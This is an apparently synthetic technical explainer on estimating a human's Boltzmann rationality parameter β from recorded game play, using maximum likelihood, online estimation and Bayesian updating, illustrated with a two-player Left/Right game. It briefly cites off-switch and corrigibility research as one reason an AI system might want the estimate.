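# Estimating a human's rationality parameter from recorded play by maximum likelihood

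## What the rationality parameter means

The rationality parameter, usually written β, measures how strongly a person's choices favour better actions over worse ones. It comes from a model of choice in which people make large mistakes less often than small ones. When β is zero, the person's choices don't depend on the payoffs, and as β increases, the person comes closer to taking the best action every time. An observer who knows the rules and payoffs of a game can estimate β from a record of the person's moves, usually by maximum likelihood, which means picking the value that makes the recorded moves most probable.

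Economists call this model logit choice or quantal response, and tend to write the parameter as λ and call it the "precision". AI researchers call the model a softmax policy or Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula for the states of a gas has the same form. In that formula β is the inverse of temperature, but some papers use β for the temperature itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) does this, so its β is 0 for a perfectly rational human and infinite for a random one, the reverse of the convention used below.

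### The choice rule

Suppose the game is in state s and the person can take any of several actions a. The model gives the probability π(a|s) of each action as

π(a|s) = ρ(a|s) exp(β Q(s,a)) / Z(s)

Q(s,a) is the action value, the payoff the person can expect from taking a in s, including later payoffs. ρ(a|s) is the prior policy, the habitual or default probabilities the person falls back on when payoffs have no influence. Many studies assume that it is uniform, with every action equally likely. Z(s) is the sum of ρ(a|s) exp(β Q(s,a)) over all available actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar, 2018) applies the rule in this form to both players of a game, each with its own β and prior policy.

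The rule is easier to read when it compares two actions, because Z(s) then cancels:

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = log [ρ(a|s) / ρ(b|s)] + β [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]

The left side is the log-odds of a against b, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The right side is the log-odds under the prior policy plus β times the difference in value between the actions. β is therefore the slope of the log-odds against that difference, and each extra unit of value multiplies the odds by exp(β). With β = 0, the person follows the prior policy. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of the best action approaches 1, provided that the prior policy gives it any probability. β can also be negative. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe the limit at minus infinity as a perfectly "anti-rational" actor, who always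 picks the worst outcome.

The running example is a small game in which two players each choose Left or Right without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 1 if both choose Left, 2 if both choose Right, and 0 otherwise. One player is a human, who chose Right in 73 of 100 rounds.

How good Right is for the human depends on the other player. If the other player goes Right with probability q, then Right is worth 2q to the human and Left is worth 1 − q. Take the simplest case, in which the other player in effect tosses a fair coin. Right is then worth 1, Left 0.5, and the value gap is 0.5. With a uniform prior policy the rule becomes P(Right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β/2)), which gives:

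| β | Probability that the human goes Right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 99% |

The human's 73 rounds out of 100 match the row for β = 2. This estimate assumes that the partner chooses moves by tossing a coin and that the prior policy is uniform, and the record of the human's moves doesn't establish either assumption.

The value of β also depends on the units of payoff. If the same payoffs were counted in hundredths, the value gap would be 50 and the same behaviour would give β = 0.02. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, point out that adding a constant to every payoff leaves the predictions unchanged, while multiplying the payoffs by a constant changes them. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that any claim about the "right" temperature is meaningless until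 someone fixes the scale of the rewards. A β of 2 therefore means little without a statement of what one unit of payoff is.

### Random error in judging values

One long-standing justification for this formula, over the many others that also rise with value, is what economists call a random utility model. It assumes that people choose the action that looks best to them but misjudge the actions' values. At each decision, the person perceives Q(s,a) plus a new random error for each action, and takes the action with the highest perceived value. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the rule with a uniform prior policy, and 1/β is the scale of the errors.

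In the example, the human goes Left whenever the two errors favour Left by more than the value gap of 0.5. With β = 2, each error has a standard deviation of about 0.64, more than the gap itself, and the human goes Left 27% of the time. The errors would have to favour Left by more to overcome a wider gap, so mistakes that lose more value are rarer.

The Gumbel distribution is an attractive assumption because it is linked to independence of irrelevant alternatives, an axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)*, a historical survey from 2014, credits Holman and Marley with the proof that Gumbel errors produce choices obeying the axiom, and the economist Daniel McFadden with the converse in 1974. Pitis cites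 a more careful version of the converse by Yellott, which covers independent, identically distributed errors and at least three alternatives.

The axiom also leads directly to the exponential, without any assumption about how errors arise. Suppose the ratio of the probabilities of a and b depends only on their value gap, through an increasing function ψ. With a third action c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂) for any two gaps. The only increasing functions with that property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). The third action is necessary because, as Pitis notes, any increasing function of the gap satisfies the axiom when there are only two actions. In the Left/Right game, the exponential shape is therefore an assumption that the axiom does not support.

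A well-known objection to the axiom, which goes back to Debreu in 1960, is that near-duplicate options together receive too much probability. In Pitis's version, a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. With a uniform prior policy, the rule gives the ten paraphrases about 91% of the probability and the one distinct reply about 9%. The same problem arises in a game if its list of actions splits what the player regards as a single move into several. The prior policy can fix this by dividing the prior probability of a single move among the duplicates, but then somebody has to decide what counts as a duplicate.

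The derivations show which assumptions lead to the formula, but not that people choose this way. Other assumptions are about as natural. For example, normally distributed errors give a slightly different curve, the probit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes this objection to the routine use of Boltzmann rationality in AI research and calls for richer models of bounded rationality. The formula is probably popular as much because it is convenient as because of the axioms.

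The error reading suggests that β should rise with experience. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) describes β as how accurately a player with limited experience judges which action is best, and on the usual view that accuracy should improve with practice. A single β for all 100 rounds of Left/Right would then be an average over a period in which the player was still learning.

### A limit on departing from habit

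The other standard justification treats deliberation as costly. A person starts from a habit, ρ, and can move away from it towards better actions, but moving takes time and effort. The usual measure of how far they have moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) of the actual policy π from the prior policy ρ:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / ρ(a)]

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The divergence from an even split between Left and Right is 0.11 for a 73/27 split and log 2, about 0.69, for always going Right.

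Ortega and Braun reach the logarithm from a handful of postulates about the cost of changing from one state of information to another, chiefly that the costs of successive steps add up and that the cost depends on probability alone, with less probable changes costing more. Their decision-maker then maximises expected value minus the cost of the move, with 1/β as the price per unit of divergence:

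J(π) = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖ρ)

The choice rule follows in a few lines. Take β to be positive, and add a multiplier ν for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Then set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero and solve:

Q(a) − (1/β) (log [π(a)/ρ(a)] + 1) − ν = 0

log [π(a)/ρ(a)] = β Q(a) − (1 + βν)

π(a) = ρ(a) exp(β Q(a)) × a constant

The constant is the same for every action, so it must be 1/Z. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) gives the same derivation and notes that J is strictly concave, so this policy is the only maximum.

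In the example with the coin-tossing partner, at β = 2, splitting evenly out of habit earns 0.75 a round with no penalty. Always going Right earns 1, but the penalty for departing from habit is 0.35, which leaves 0.65. The 73/27 split earns about 0.87 with a penalty of 0.05, which leaves 0.81, the most of the three. With a penalty this large, a player does better by making some mistakes than by always going Right.

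The model does not assume that people do this calculation in their heads. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, assume that the agent cannot reason about the cost at all. It tries to maximise its expected value but runs out of resources, and its interrupted planning looks like an optimal trade-off only to an outside observer. Grau-Moya and colleagues limit the total divergence over a whole game and obtain β as the multiplier on that limit. A high limit corresponds to a large β.

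In the first account, β measures how sharp a person's judgement is, and in the second, how little effort thinking takes them. Choice frequencies alone do not distinguish the two. The second account includes the prior policy ρ from the start. The first can include it only as a fixed bonus of (1/β) log ρ(a) added to each action's perceived value, which is valid algebra but a stranger assumption to make about a person.

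### When the other player makes mistakes too

The coin-tossing partner made the action values easy to compute. A real partner also responds to payoffs, and if the partner's mistakes follow the same kind of rule, each player's action values depend on the other's noisy policy. To handle this, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined the quantal response equilibrium in 1995. It is a set of policies in which every player chooses noisily in favour of better actions, given the equally noisy play of the others. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) restates their definition and describes the equilibrium as a statistical version of the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's payoffs include random errors with a mean of zero.

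How often a human with a given β chooses each action depends on what the other player does. In Left/Right, a human with β = 1 and a uniform prior policy goes Right 62% of the time against a coin-tosser. A partner with the same β and prior policy would also respond to the human's choices. If that partner goes Right 62% of the time, the value gap widens from 0.5 to 0.87, and the human goes Right 70% of the time. The partner then goes Right more often too, and these adjustments continue until both go Right about 80% of the time.

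Quantal response equilibrium makes the strong assumption that every player has correct beliefs about the others' error-prone play, as *M Equilibrium* (2018) stresses in proposing an alternative. Wright and Leyton-Brown add that in the games they consider, where each player makes one simultaneous move, an equilibrium exists for every non-negative precision but need not be unique. An AI system that is itself the other player can often do without the equilibrium, because it has a record of its own policy and can treat the human's choices as a noisy best response to that policy. This assumes that the human has a fair idea of how the AI system plays.

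### What the estimator takes as known

In a known game, the estimator takes the states, actions, transitions (how moves lead from one state to the next) and payoffs as given. The payoffs have to be the ones the human is playing for, which may differ from those in the rulebook. If someone tires of going Right and tries Left for variety, the estimator counts the round as a mistake and lowers its estimate of β, even though the person had a reason. The known game does not include the other player's policy or the human's prior policy, so the estimator has to supply both.

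In games that last several moves, Q includes what happens later, so estimating β also requires an assumption about how the person will play after the current move. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between action values that assume perfect play from the next move on and values that assume the person will keep making mistakes at the same rate. In the second case, Q itself depends on β. Left/Right doesn't require this assumption because each round can be treated as a single decision.

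Estimating β is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, and the two are easy to confuse because they use the same formula. In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst doesn't know the rewards and tries to infer them from behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the purpose as inferring "a representation of an agent's preferences", and Boltzmann rationality is one of the usual assumptions about how preferences turn into actions. Cundy and Filan hold β fixed and solve for the rewards. Here the rewards are fixed and we solve for β. If both were unknown, we could estimate only the product of β and the payoff scale from the choices.

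### Why an AI system would want the number

The simplest use of β is to predict what a human will do. Against a human who goes Right 73% of the time, an AI partner earns 1.46 a round by going Right and 0.27 by going Left, and it can work this out from the raw frequency alone. With β, it can also predict choices under payoffs the human has not met yet. If the reward for both going Right doubled to 4, a human with β = 2 facing the coin-tosser should go Right about 95% of the time. In computer games, where the aim may be a fair contest, Grau-Moya and colleagues estimate an opponent's β in order to set the machine's own β near it or a chosen margin above. The use most relevant to safety is deciding how far a machine should defer to a human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that can act at once or first let a human switch it off. If the robot is certain what its action is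 worth to the human, it has reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational. If it is uncertain, the human's decision is useful information, as long as the human does not err too often. As an example of a human who does, they give a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, which should not offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds, under several models of bounded rationality, that the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), which uses a probability of rational choice instead of β, found cases with two machines in which one of them sought supervision more as the human became less rational.

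## How the maximum likelihood fit works

To fit β, the analyst records each decision as the state s the human faced and the action a they took. The analyst then computes the action value Q(s,a) for every action available in those states, including those the human did not take. Once the analyst chooses a prior policy, the choice rule gives the probability of each recorded action as a function of β alone. The analyst then finds the β that maximizes the product of these probabilities.

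Roth, Reig and colleagues followed this procedure in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (2019) with 40 people who each played 35 rounds against a humanoid robot. In every round the player chose one of eight gates. The screen showed each gate's reward, penalty and probability of having a guard behind it, so the action values were simple to calculate. A gate with a reward of 8, a penalty of 4 and a one-in-four chance of a guard is worth 8 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 5 points. The fitted β for all the players together was 0.54, so one extra point of value multiplied the odds of choosing a gate by about 1.7.

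Few games display the odds, and errors in the action values are easy to miss because the fit returns a number even when the values are wrong. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted the parameter to language models playing a bluffing game. They disclose that their action values came from an earlier description of the game and a fixed rule of thumb about how often the other player would challenge a claim. The payoffs in that description differed from those the models played for. They therefore treat the result as a summary of how sharply choices respond to that set of values, and they don't compare it with estimates for humans.

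### The log-likelihood and its derivatives

Sums are easier to handle than products, so the analyst maximises the logarithm of the likelihood. For recorded decisions t = 1, …, n it is

ℓ(β) = Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = Σₜ [log ρ(aₜ|sₜ) + β Q(sₜ,aₜ) − log Z(sₜ)]

Adding the terms up in this way assumes that, given the state, each choice is independent of the others.

Suppose for now that Q does not depend on β. Only the last two terms then change with β, and the derivative of log Z turns out to be an average:

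d log Z(s)/dβ = Σₐ ρ(a|s) Q(s,a) exp(β Q(s,a)) / Z(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

This is the action value that a player with rationality parameter β would obtain on average in state s. Writing it as E(Q|s), the first derivative of the log-likelihood is

ℓ′(β) = Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − E(Q|sₜ)]

The slope is therefore the total value of the actions the human took minus the expected total under the model at that β. If the human's total is higher, the slope is positive and a higher β fits better. At the maximum the two totals are equal. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) calls this property "conservation of total payoffs". For a given set of decisions, the fitted β therefore depends only on the total value of the actions taken. Two people who faced the same decisions get the same β if one made a single mistake that lowered the total by 10 and the other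 made ten mistakes that each lowered it by 1.

Differentiating again gives

ℓ″(β) = −Σₜ Var(Q|sₜ)

where Var(Q|s) is the variance of the action value in state s when the player chooses with that β. A variance cannot be negative, so the log-likelihood is concave: its slope never increases. If at least one recorded state offered actions of different value, the slope strictly decreases and the curve has at most one peak.

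This makes the search simple. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) uses bisection, which starts from a preset interval, checks the sign of the slope at the midpoint, and keeps the half that must contain the peak. Ten steps narrow the interval [0, 10] to a width of about 0.01.

The second derivative also gives the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over repeated samples. With enough data it is approximately

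standard error = 1 / √(Σₜ Var(Q|sₜ))

evaluated at the estimate. The log-likelihood has a sharp peak, and β a small standard error, when the human faced many decisions in which the model expects a real mixture of better and worse actions. Decisions that the model treats as foregone conclusions add almost nothing.

### The Left/Right record

In the running example, the human went Right in 73 of 100 rounds. The human's prior policy is uniform, and the other player follows its own uniform prior policy. Right is worth 1 and Left is worth 0.5, so the human's choices were worth 73 × 1 + 27 × 0.5 = 86.5 in total. The expected total under the model is 50 + 50 P(Right).

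| β | Log-likelihood | Slope (observed minus expected value) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −69.3 | 11.5 |
| 1 | −60.9 | 5.4 |
| 2 | −58.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −60.6 | −4.4 |
| 5 | −75.4 | −9.7 |

The slope reaches zero just below β = 2. With only one kind of decision and two actions, we can solve for the exact point. The model has to predict Right 73% of the time, so β times the value gap must equal the log-odds, log(73/27) = 0.995. Dividing by the gap of 0.5 gives an estimate of 1.99.

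The variance of Q in each round is 0.5² × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.049. Over 100 rounds this adds up to 4.93, and the standard error is 1/√4.93 = 0.45. An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 2.9, so even 100 rounds of a very simple game leave β uncertain by a factor of more than two. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it would take 400 rounds.

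The interval accounts only for randomness in the human's choices. If the other player did not choose as if by coin toss, the value gap is wrong, and so is the estimate at the centre of the interval.

### Players who make no mistakes

The fit works less well for skilled players. Suppose the human's true β is 10. They go Right 99.3% of the time, and the probability of 100 rounds without a Left is 0.993307¹⁰⁰, or about 51%. The human's choices in such a record are worth 100 in total, the most possible. The expected total under the model is less than 100 at every finite β, so the likelihood keeps rising as β grows, and the estimate is infinite.

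The other half of the samples contain at least one error. With exactly one error, the estimate is log(99)/0.5 = 9.2, and with two it is 7.8. A sample of 100 rounds therefore gives an estimate that is either infinite or below the true value. The human would have to play about 450 rounds to have a 95% chance of making at least one error.

Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The Left/Right fit is a logistic regression with a single coefficient, β, on the value gap. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) credits Albert and Anderson with showing in 1984 that the estimate is infinite exactly when the predictors separate the two outcomes perfectly. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) reports that this can happen even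 with far more observations than coefficients. The estimate of β is infinite if every recorded choice was the best available action and at least one was better than an alternative.

The same condition applies with more than two actions. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) describes the general case, in which the estimate doesn't exist because the data's summary statistic lies on the edge of its possible range. Here that statistic is the total value of the chosen actions, which reaches its maximum when the person makes no errors. The fitted model then gives zero probability to every outcome except the one observed, and 100 rounds are too few to justify that conclusion about a person.

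An error-free record still rules out low values. A player with β = 7 would play 100 rounds without a mistake only about 5% of the time, so 7 is a reasonable lower limit. After a single error, the range is still wide. The usual 95% interval, which contains the values of β whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, runs from about 6 to 15.

Software can hide the problem by returning a finite estimate near the upper limit of its search. For an error-free record, bisection returns almost exactly 10 on an interval from 0 to 10, and almost exactly 50 on an interval from 0 to 50. An estimate at the upper limit usually means that the likelihood was still rising there.

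### Negative estimates

Because the log-likelihood is concave, the estimate has the same sign as the slope at β = 0, where the model's policy equals the prior policy. The estimate is therefore negative whenever the human's choices were worth less in total than the prior policy would have earned on average in the same states. For example, if the human went Right in only 40 of the 100 rounds, the estimate would be log(40/60)/0.5 = −0.81.

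A negative estimate of β can arise by chance. Someone with a true β of 0.5 goes Right 56% of the time and has about a 9% chance of going Right in fewer than 50 rounds out of 100. A negative estimate can also mean that the analyst has the payoffs wrong or that the person misunderstands the game. Many analysts allow only values of zero or more, so they estimate β = 0 for all these records, which doesn't show how far the person's rate of going Right fell below the prior policy's.

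Grau-Moya and colleagues give negative values a different meaning. Their model has a single reward function, and each player's β can have either sign. A human with a large positive β helps the machine earn the reward, while one with a large negative β skilfully prevents it, so they use the absolute value of the estimate when matching the machine's strength to the human's. The sign of β therefore depends on whose payoffs are used to compute Q. A person playing well for their own payoffs would look anti-rational to an observer who scored every move by the opponent's payoffs.

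### When action values depend on β

So far Q has stayed the same for every β. This holds in a one-move game against a player whose policy is known. In games with many moves, Q depends on β whenever the analyst assumes that the person will go on making mistakes. The derivative then gains a term:

ℓ′(β) = Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − E(Q|sₜ)] + β Σₜ [Q̇(sₜ,aₜ) − E(Q̇|sₜ)]

where Q̇ is the rate at which Q changes with β. The second derivative still contains minus a sum of variances, but it also contains terms in Q̇ and in the rate of change of Q̇, and these can have either sign. Concavity is no longer assured, so a search that climbs to the nearest peak can miss a higher one.

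The likelihood can have a second peak, as in a two-step decision where a person can stop and collect 0.9 or continue to a choice between 1 and 0. Suppose that the prior policy is uniform at both steps, the record contains only first choices, and the person stopped half the time. Two values of β fit this record perfectly. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. At β = 2.2, the person would take the 1 over the 0 nine times in ten, so continuing is worth 0.9, the same as stopping. For values in between, continuing is worth less than 0.9, and the model predicts more stopping than the record contains. The likelihood therefore has two equal peaks with a shallow dip between them. Recording the second choices would distinguish the two values, because a person with β = 0 takes the 1 half the time and a person with β = 2.2 takes it 90% of the time. An analyst who assumed perfect play at the second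 step would value continuing at 1 and find only the peak at zero.

Q also depends on β when the other player's policy does. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds to the other's noisy policy, so changing β changes both policies and therefore both sets of action values. If both players in Left/Right share one β, a human who goes Right 73% of the time faces a partner who does the same. The value gap is then 1.19, and the estimate of β falls from 1.99 to 0.84.

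Equilibria can also come in separate families. Suppose instead that both players have settled on Left and go Right only 10% of the time. Left is then the better choice by 0.7, and a β of 3.1 reproduces their play exactly. But this equilibrium is not on the curve that starts from random play at β = 0, because along that curve the players go Right more often as β rises. An analyst who searched only that curve would report β = 0 for two people who coordinate quite well. Bland and Turocy note that several local peaks are "not uncommon" in equilibrium fits, even along a single curve.

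Finding the equilibrium for a given β is awkward. Bland's *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* explains that starting from a guess and repeatedly computing each player's response to the other may not converge. It recommends an algorithm that traces the curve of equilibria in small steps. For games with several equilibria, Bland's *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (2026) proposes a simulation method.

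A common shortcut is to compute the action values from how often the other player actually chose each action, and hold them fixed, instead of computing the equilibrium. The likelihood is then concave again, but the estimates can be very different. Bland and Turocy show this with data from a version of matching pennies in which one player gains from matching and the other from mismatching. For periods 33 to 48 the two methods nearly agree, with estimates of 3.31 from the equilibrium and 3.34 from the shortcut. For the last four periods the equilibrium method gives infinity and the shortcut gives zero.

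The play in those four periods was close to the Nash equilibrium, so the equilibrium method estimated perfect rationality. But each player chose the better reply to the other's actual frequencies less than half the time. Their combined payoff was lower than they would have earned by tossing coins, so the shortcut put β at its lower limit. Near a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise, the value gaps are close to zero, and small changes in the observed frequencies can reverse which action looks better. In *Application*, Bland warns that the shortcut, which he had used in earlier work, can produce unreliable results.

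An AI system that is itself the other player needs neither method, because it can compute the human's action values from its own policy.

### Estimating β during play

A system that adapts to a person has to revise its estimate as new moves come in. Grau-Moya and colleagues built an online estimator for this purpose. It starts from a joint value Q(s, b, a) for each combination of the machine's action b and the human's action a. Since the human cannot see the machine's simultaneous move, the algorithm turns the joint values into values for the human's own actions:

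Q(s,a) = (1/β₀) log Σ_b ρ₀(b|s) exp(β₀ Q(s,b,a))

Here β₀ and ρ₀ are the machine's rationality parameter and prior policy. As β₀ approaches zero, the formula becomes a plain average over ρ₀, as with the coin-tossing partner. For large positive β₀, it approaches the value of the human's action when the machine makes the most helpful reply.

After each move, the algorithm slightly adjusts the joint values using the latest reward and its current estimate of the human's β. It then moves that estimate a little in the direction of the slope. The advantage of this method is that the machine has to learn only one number instead of a probability for every action in every state.

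The algorithm computes a simplified slope, observed minus expected value, treating Q as fixed. But Q includes later payoffs, so it depends on the β being estimated. If the algorithm converges, it does so where observed and expected values are equal, which need not be the peak of the full likelihood. If the human follows the model, the two values are also equal on average at the true β, so the shortcut loses some information but need not mislead in a long record.

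### What the regret bound guarantees

Grau-Moya and colleagues support their estimator with a theorem about regret, a standard measure of performance for methods that learn as they go. Let Lⱼ(β) be minus the log-likelihood of the moves in round j, where a round can contain many moves, and let βⱼ be the estimate in use at that point. After R rounds the regret is

Regret = Σⱼ Lⱼ(βⱼ) − min over u of Σⱼ Lⱼ(u)

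Regret is the likelihood lost by using the running estimates instead of the single value that fits best in hindsight. The theorem bounds regret by a constant times √R, where R is the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The paper concludes from this that the method "guarantees correct approximation" of β against an opponent who does not change.

A bound of this order is standard for online gradient descent, which takes a small step down the slope after each round. *Logarithmic Regret for Online Gradient Descent Beyond Strong Convexity* (2018) lists the conditions as convex losses, a bounded set of permitted values and bounded slopes. With Q fixed, the likelihood of β meets these conditions as long as β stays within a finite interval. If Q changes alongside β, convexity can fail for the reasons given above. The paper's appendix proves its results on the value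 of the game but not the regret theorem, so it does not explain how the bound would hold if convexity fails.

Even if the bound holds, the conclusion about β doesn't follow. Regret measures lost likelihood, and an estimate can be far from the true β while losing very little likelihood. Suppose the other player in Left/Right goes Right exactly one time in three. Right and Left are then both worth 2/3 to the human, and with a uniform prior policy the model predicts an even split for every β. An estimator that always returned 7, or returned random values, would have zero regret whatever the human's β was.

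Less extreme cases are more common. With the coin-tossing partner, an error of 5 in β is almost undetectable when the human is skilled. Mistaking β = 2 for β = 7 lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.39 per choice, while mistaking 10 for 15 lowers it by 0.011, and mistaking 15 for 20 lowers it by less than 0.001.

Low regret implies an accurate estimate if the expected loss has a minimum amount of curvature, a property the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) defines as strong convexity. If the second derivative of the expected loss in each round is at least α, an estimate that misses the true β by d has an expected loss at least αd²/2 higher than the true β does. If the average regret goes to zero, the average squared error then does too. For the rationality parameter, α is the smallest variance of Q, summed over the moves in a round, anywhere in the permitted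 interval. In Left/Right, the variance per choice is 0.049 near β = 2 but only about 0.00001 at β = 20, so the guarantee for an interval that includes 20 is too weak to be of much practical use. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025), which studies a related problem of inferring changing preferences from decisions, bounds regret and parameter error in separate results, and the bound on parameter error depends on how sensitive the decisions are to the parameters.

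The theorem also covers a human whose play changes over time. In this version the comparison is with the best value for each round separately, and the bound becomes

√R (1 + Σⱼ (uⱼ₊₁ − uⱼ)²)

where uⱼ is the β that best fits round j on its own. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that the bound can grow without limit if these values keep moving. But they move even when the human does not change, because each comes from a finite sample. If every round consisted of 100 choices like those in the running example, each uⱼ would have a standard error of 0.45, and successive values would differ by an average squared amount of about 0.4. The sum would grow in proportion to R and the average regret bound would rise instead of vanishing. A single error-free round would make it infinite unless the algorithm restricted β to an interval.

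The estimator may still work well. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested it on simulated opponents, and those tests are better evidence of its accuracy than the theorem.

### Bayesian updating

A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability distribution over β and updates it after each choice by multiplying the probability of each β by the probability that β gave to the action the human took. The result is a distribution instead of a point, so it shows how uncertain the estimate is and stays finite when the human makes no mistakes. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, worked out this update for quantal response with a uniform prior policy and non-negative β.

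When the person faces the same decision repeatedly, the update is very simple. The distribution always has the form

f(β; u, n) ∝ exp(βu) / (Σₐ exp(β Q(a)))ⁿ

and after the person takes action a, the analyst adds Q(a) to u and 1 to n. These two numbers summarise the whole record. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz suggest starting from u equal to a small negative number and n = 0. With u = −0.1, this is a gently falling exponential curve with a mean of 10. After the 100 rounds of Left/Right, u would be 86.4 and n would be 100.

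If the person faces several different decisions, the analyst must keep a separate count for each. If the action values can vary continuously, no fixed-size summary is available, and Guo and Gmytrasiewicz suggest either sorting the values into a limited number of types or computing the distribution numerically. The numerical method takes little computation with a single parameter, because a computer can evaluate the likelihood at a few hundred values of β and add up the results.

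In one example, a person chooses among actions worth 0, 2 and 10. The mean of the distribution over β starts at 10.0, rises to 10.25 after three choices of the best action, and reaches only 10.53 after thirty. The best action is so far ahead that any β above about 1 predicts nearly perfect play, so the flawless choices rule out small values and leave the rest of the starting distribution as it was. If the thirty choices are instead spread evenly over the three actions, the mean falls to 0.03.

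The starting distribution therefore matters a great deal for skilled players and very little for others. Applying the same kind of exponential start to Left/Right gives these means for β:

| Mean of starting distribution | After 73 Rights in 100 rounds | After 100 Rights in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 110 |

Analysts whose initial estimates of the rationality parameter differ by a factor of 100 end up with similar estimates when the record contains 27 mistakes, but still differ by more than a factor of ten when it contains none. Without any mistakes, the Bayesian estimate is finite only because of what the analyst assumed before seeing any moves.

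A similar effect occurs at the lower end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun note that when the best-fitting β is zero, any starting distribution that puts weight on larger values raises the estimate, so they report such cases as upper limits on β.

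## How the assumed prior policies change the estimate

The estimate of β depends on the prior policies the analyst assumes for the two players. The human's prior policy enters the log-odds directly, and the other player's enters through the value gap. These policies are separate from the prior distribution over β that a Bayesian analyst uses.

### The human's own prior policy

With two actions and one value gap, the estimate is

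β = (observed log-odds − prior log-odds) / value gap

In the running example, the observed log-odds are 0.995, and the value gap against a coin-tossing partner is 0.5. The table gives the estimate for several prior policies. The last column shows each fitted model's predicted probability that the human goes Right if the rewards are swapped, so that the reward is 2 when both players go Left and 1 when both go Right.

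| Assumed prior probability of Right | Estimate of β | Predicted rate of Right after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 1.18 | 45% |
| 0.73 | 0 | 73% |
| 0.8 | −0.78 | 86% |

All four models fit the original 100 rounds perfectly, but they predict very different play in the next game. In the first row, the human goes Right because it has the higher payoff, and would mostly stop after the swap. In the third row, the human goes Right purely out of habit.

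A wrong prior policy causes a larger error when the actions are closer in value. If the human's real prior probability of Right is 0.6, the analyst assumes 0.5, and the gap in value is 0.5, the estimate is too high by log(1.5)/0.5, or 0.81. If the payoff for both going Right were 4, the gap would be 1.5 and the same mistake would add only 0.27.

### The other player's prior policy

In the simplest case, the other player ignores payoffs and follows a fixed prior policy, so the human's action values are averages over that policy. In the next table, the human's own prior policy stays uniform and only the analyst's assumption about the other player changes.

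| Other player's prior probability of Left | Value of Right | Value of Left | Estimate of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.97 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | undefined |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −2.49 |

This assumption can distort the estimate more than the previous one, because the value gap is in the denominator. As the assumed probability of Left approaches two thirds, the gap shrinks and the estimate grows without limit. At exactly two thirds, every β fits equally well. Just beyond that point, the estimate is a large negative number.

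An other player who responds to payoffs needs a rationality parameter too. The online estimator of Grau-Moya and colleagues allows for one. With β′ for that parameter and ρ′ for the other player's prior policy, its formula for the human's action values is

Q(a) = (1/β′) log Σ_b ρ′(b) exp(β′ Q(a,b))

As before, the result is the average under ρ′ when β′ is zero and the best outcome when β′ is very large. At the other extreme, as Ortega and Lee point out, a very negative β′ gives the worst outcome that any action b of the other player could bring. With a uniform ρ′, Left/Right gives:

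| β′ | Value of Right | Value of Left | Estimate of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| very large | 2 | 1 | 0.99 |

A more helpful partner widens the gap between Right and Left, so it takes a smaller β to explain the same 73 rounds.

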